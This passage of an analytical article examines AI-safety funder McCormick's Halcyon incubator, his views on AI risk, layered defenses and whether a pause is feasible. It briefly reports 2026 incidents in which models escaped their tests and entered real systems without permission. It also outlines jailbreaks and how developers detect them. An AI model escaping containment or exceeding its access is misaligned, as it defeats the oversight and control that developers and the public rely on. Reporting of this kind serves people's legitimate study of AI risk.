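In October 2025 McCormick said that Halcyon had started 16 organizations and helped them raise about $250 million in two years. His undated Founder Lodge profile gives more than 20 organizations and more than $300 million, and Granted AI gives 20 organizations and more than $350 million. These figures could all be right if they are from different dates, but none comes with a list of organizations or funding rounds. "Started" could mean that Halcyon thought of the idea and recruited the founders, or that it gave early help to people who were already starting something.

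Goodfire had raised about $57 million by October 2025, or about 23 percent of the total McCormick gave that month. He did not say how much each of the other organizations had raised. Goodfire's next round was worth $150 million, which would bring the total to about $400 million even if no other organization raised more. Goodfire would account for just over half of that. Asymmetric's $4.2 million would add about 1 percent. The "$300m+" and "$350 million" figures therefore probably date from before February 2026 or leave out Goodfire's $150 million round.

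Adding up money also understates the importance of nonprofits. Transluce and Goodfire are doing the same kind of job at OpenAI, but only Goodfire can sell shares to investors who hope it will be worth billions. A policy group that helped pass a good law on a budget of $2 million would barely change Halcyon's total.

The money raised measures how much investors and donors were willing to pay, and investors pay for expected profit. The $150 million Goodfire raised counts the same whether its investors care about preventing an AI catastrophe or expect hospitals and drug companies to buy its software. To judge what Goodfire did for safety, we would need to know what it found or fixed, and whether AI developers changed their models as a result.

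The total also doesn't measure what Halcyon added. If Halcyon, Work-Bench and South Park Commons, all early backers of Goodfire, each counted the full $207 million the company raised, together they would report $621 million. Halcyon's contribution is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If Ho would otherwise have started the same company a year later, Halcyon added one year of Goodfire's work. If he would have stayed at RippleMatch, Halcyon deserves much more of the credit.

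Some incubators ask their founders how much difference the program made, which Halcyon's totals don't measure. Participants in Catalyze Impact's pilot program reported that it either made their organization possible or sped up their progress by an average of 11 months. These answers are weak evidence, because founders may flatter a program that helped them.

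## What does McCormick think about AI risk and the pace of AI development?

McCormick backs these organizations because he expects AI to change all of society, for better and for worse. He is enthusiastic about its potential in medicine and education, and told The Delphi Podcast that he is "not a Luddite". But he named four ways it could do great harm. An authoritarian government could use AI to watch all its citizens and keep itself in power permanently. Malicious people could use it to make a pandemic virus. AI could make cyberattacks on companies and governments much easier. And people could lose control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

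McCormick described the pandemic risk as already present, saying OpenAI and Anthropic had found that their released models made it easier for "a relative amateur" to create a dangerous virus. A few minutes later he said the help would matter more to someone with scientific training. Both claims go further than the companies did. When Anthropic added protections against biological misuse to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it could not rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them. OpenAI gave a similar reason for its precautions with ChatGPT agent that July.

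McCormick worries about cyberattacks partly because of AI agents. To do an employee's job, an agent needs an employee's access to code, private data and customers, so each new agent gives attackers another way in. He also expects countries such as North Korea and China to try to steal AI models.

McCormick called loss of control one of the more extreme risks and associates it with Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He thinks people can take AI risk seriously without believing in loss of control. That risk looked less remote by the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed that models had escaped from their tests and got into real computer systems without permission (Fortune, 2026). These incidents were the same kind of failure as the catastrophe Yudkowsky fears, but far smaller.

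He is less worried about job losses in the long run, because he thinks people will find new work and new sources of meaning, as they have after earlier inventions. But he worries that AI could put people out of work too fast for them to adapt, and that the resulting anger could destabilize American politics.

### Defense in depth

McCormick's general answer to misuse is "defense in depth", meaning protection at several points so that one failure does not lead to disaster. His example was someone trying to make a pandemic virus.

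The first layer is the training data. Some developers of biological AI models leave out data on viruses so that the models learn less about them. The second layer is testing and further training. Staff try to get dangerous answers out of a finished model, and if they succeed, the developer trains it to stop giving them. The third layer is detection. Users may still find a jailbreak, a way of getting around the model's training, so the developer looks for jailbreak attempts as they happen and flags or removes the users who make them.

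The last layer is outside the AI companies and includes stockpiles of masks, as well as vaccines and antiviral drugs that scientists can develop quickly against a new virus. McCormick said that Halcyon was working on both kinds of protection. MATS also lists metagenomic surveillance among the projects Halcyon would support. This kind of surveillance involves reading all the genetic material in a sample, such as wastewater, to spot a new virus early.

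If each of the four layers misses one attempt in five and the failures are independent, only one attempt in 625 gets through. But the failures are often not independent. Someone who downloads an open model can strip out its safety training and use it where no developer is watching. That leaves two layers, and one attempt in 25 gets through. McCormick asked whether open-source developers and Chinese companies would be as careful as Anthropic, which is a good reason to spend money on the last layer, since masks work no matter which model the attacker used.

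These layers do little about surveillance, since a government that wants to spy on its citizens can train a model to do it. Nothing on the MATS list directly addresses that risk either.

### The four quadrants

At Halcyon's retreat for leaders from AI and AI security, the hosts drew two crossing lines on the floor. One ran from slowing AI development to speeding it up, and the other from centralizing AI to decentralizing it. Guests stood in the quadrant that matched what they thought the world should do.

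The case for slowing down is that society gets more time to learn how to use AI well. The case for speeding up is that the benefits arrive sooner and that a dictatorship might otherwise get to superintelligence first. McCormick finds the concern about a dictatorship most persuasive if a "fast takeoff" is possible, in which AI becomes good enough at AI research to keep improving itself. If each unit of improvement leads to another 1.2 units, the tenth round adds about six times as much as the starting unit. If it leads to only 0.8, the tenth round adds about a tenth as much, and progress gradually stops. If each unit leads to more than one further unit, whoever starts first could stay ahead permanently.

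A powerful model that anyone could run for almost nothing might cause chaos. Centralizing AI would keep dangerous abilities in fewer hands, but a single owner of superintelligence could become a tyrant. McCormick would probably aim for something in between, with several developers at about the same level keeping one another in check, as nuclear powers do.

He said that his position on this map shifts, so his rule for Halcyon is to back projects that would be useful in every quadrant. In practice, though, he stays mainly in the faster half. When Shaughnessy suggested that slowing down was out of the question, McCormick roughly agreed, because the companies were racing and the Trump administration wanted them to go faster.

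Some of Halcyon's projects pass his test more easily than others. Masks and screening of DNA orders are useful whether AI develops quickly or slowly. Interpretability is a harder case. McCormick tells investors that it makes models both better and safer, but someone who wants to slow AI down may not want better models. The secret company's secure computing centers would protect models from theft, but they would also add an enormous amount of computing power. Insurance that makes AI agents easier to sell has the same problem.

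### Defensive acceleration

McCormick said "defensive acceleration" was a good description of what Halcyon cares about. The idea comes from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Buterin (2025) argues in *d/acc* for speeding up protective technologies more than those that help attackers, and for favoring technologies that spread power instead of concentrating it. His examples include air filtering, open-source vaccines and more secure software. McCormick shares the preference for defense but is less committed to decentralization.

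Buterin says the most compelling criticism he received of this approach came from people in AI safety, who argued that it may take too long. The world could build all these defenses if it had 50 years, they said, but if AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, society also has to slow down the dangerous technology. The objection applies to Halcyon too. A warehouse full of masks helps against a virus, but it does not stop a superintelligent system that can choose another method of attack.

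Buterin accepts much of this. He would first make people who use, provide or build AI liable for the damage it does. If that were not enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI hardware could contain a chip that stops it from running unless three international bodies all sign an approval each week. Nobody could exempt one machine, or one army, without exempting all of them. He sees this as a temporary delay, because a task that needs a supercomputer today may run on a laptop five years later.

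The thinker whose view McCormick cites as the sensible middle ground wants a way to pause AI development as well as better defenses, but McCormick adopted only the call for defenses. Some of the work around Halcyon could still help with a pause, because governments would need tools to check that everyone was complying. The MATS list includes monitoring large computing clusters, and Lucid Computing, a possible Halcyon investment, develops ways to check where AI chips are.

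### Is a pause really impossible?

McCormick granted that a pause might give the world useful time to prepare, but he called it "totally not feasible". He did not think the US would pass a law requiring one. Even if it did, he asked, how would it get China and other developers to stop?

People who want a pause reply that the US should negotiate for China's cooperation. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 through a slowdown that the US and China could each verify, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). AI companies would disclose almost everything except their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders could check their work. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) explains that the group would prefer the US to pause AI research first, to buy time and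 show China that it was serious, and then try hard to reach a deal. If China insisted on racing, the US would resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead.

This plan answers McCormick's question about China better than his question about Congress. Its supporters know its political prospects are poor. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios that it was still good to recommend the right policy to people who probably wouldn't listen. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* goes further and calls for a ban on developing superintelligence anywhere. More than 125 UK lawmakers support its campaign, but that is far from a law, and most leading AI companies are American.

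Developers slowed some of their work in 2026. After their models escaped that summer, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some evaluations while they added more monitoring and guardrails, according to Fortune.

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the key passage. The delay would last at least six weeks, until January, and would give Anthropic time to improve the model's security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted it.

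In each of these short, voluntary delays, the company chose when to stop and restart, and its rivals could keep working. A binding general pause would cover every leading developer and need governments to enforce it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. By that measure, the delay used up 12 to 23 percent of the lead. Lifland welcomed Amodei's essay as a step in the right direction, but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

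Amodei favors slower AI development but not a general pause. Like McCormick, he considers a pause infeasible, but he also calls it undesirable, and he runs a company that would lose business if one happened. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes Amodei's announcement as the sequel to a September essay calling for a slowdown. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), his legislative proposals include a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. The limit would bind every company the law covered and is aimed at the fast takeoff McCormick described.

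OpenAI's leaders also proposed shared limits on November 30. The Next Web reported that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted AI companies to agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability and to raise each limit only once they had adequate safeguards.

Governments have done less. Axios reported in September that the US had announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents. After meeting Xi Jinping in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*. Neither government announced an agreement to slow development.

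McCormick was therefore right that no general pause was close in October 2025, and none is in force in December 2026. But "totally not feasible" now looks too strong, because two leading companies have shown that they can stop some of their work and survive, and the US and China are at least talking. The remaining obstacles are mostly political, so they could change. McCormick does not appear to have said publicly in 2026 whether any of this has changed his mind.

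### Would a small disaster help?

A small disaster might change the politics of AI. McCormick once expected AI to cause one, such as a four-day power failure on the East Coast, and thought that people would then take safety seriously. COVID made him doubt that they would. About a year into the pandemic, he told a friend who gives away more than $100 million a year for biosecurity that the world must now be preparing properly for the next one. The friend called him naive and said that people were sick of the subject, which had become a fight between left and right.

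The AI incidents of 2026 are a partial counterexample, since OpenAI and Anthropic responded by pausing some work and adding safeguards. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, called a recent incident a "warning shot" and thought such events could make it more realistic for American AI companies to coordinate their pace, according to Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’*. But a company can respond to a failure in its own tests more easily than a divided country can keep preparing for years, so COVID is the better guide to what governments would do.

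### Three routes to AGI

How much time remains for any of this depends on how AGI arrives. McCormick described three possibilities:

- Developers reach it by scaling up current methods, with more chips, energy and data. He thinks there is "a pretty good chance" of this.
- Current methods fall short, but the industry is spending so much that researchers find the missing idea anyway.
- The missing idea is so exotic that it takes a long time, perhaps because it needs quantum computers that nobody has yet built.

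He did not give probabilities for the three. He listed several things that could slow progress, including shortages of power and data, local opposition to data centers, and the difficulty of getting institutions to use AI. He thinks AI researchers often underestimate that difficulty. For some tasks, he said, AI had been better than radiologists for years, yet hospitals still didn't have enough radiologists. But a true superintelligence might not have to wait for hospitals to adopt it. It could make a fortune by trading and pay for its own data centers.

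McCormick does not think Halcyon has to know which route is correct. In his view, even a 5 percent chance of current methods producing AGI within 25 years would be enough reason to prepare.

### The asteroid argument

To explain why a small chance matters, McCormick asked listeners to imagine that an astronomer friend had spotted an asteroid heading for Earth, and that other astronomers put the chance of a disastrous collision at 10 or 20 percent. He argued that nobody would wait for certainty. People would alert the government and might spend 10 percent of the world's GDP on the problem. He then guessed that if you asked 30 random employees of OpenAI or Anthropic how likely AI is to have catastrophic consequences in the next decade, they might say about 20 percent. Shaughnessy had heard a similar figure at an Anthropic happy hour.

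The 20 percent is McCormick's guess at what other people would say, and he did not give his own estimate. The figure is much weaker evidence than an astronomer's calculation, because nobody can measure where AI is heading the way astronomers can measure an asteroid's path. Employees may exaggerate the danger because their company attracts worried people, or play it down because they are paid to build the technology.

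The comparison is also weak because AI companies are creating the risk they warn about, whereas astronomers have no effect on an asteroid's path. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers and governments can change the odds. This strengthens the case for spending on safety, but it also means that developers could reduce the risk by building more slowly.

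McCormick wants a dramatic increase in money and talent for AI safety, though he did not ask for the 10 percent of GDP in his example. He said the world spends less than a hundredth as much on reducing AI risk as on making AI more capable, and perhaps only a thousandth.

Whether McCormick's claim is right depends on what counts as spending. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent roughly $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it on data centers for AI. One percent of that is $4 billion, and 0.1% is $400 million. Donors gave far less than $4 billion to AI safety that year, so the claim is almost certainly right if it refers to donations.

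It is less certain once the AI companies' own safety work is included. Many data centers run existing products, so perhaps only $100 billion of the total might have gone toward making AI more capable. If five companies each spent $300 million on safety staff and computing, their combined $1.5 billion would be 1.5 percent of that, which is more than a hundredth. These figures are only an illustration, because the companies do not publish comparable accounts of their safety spending. To do so, they would have to decide how to count work that serves both safety and capability, such as interpretability.
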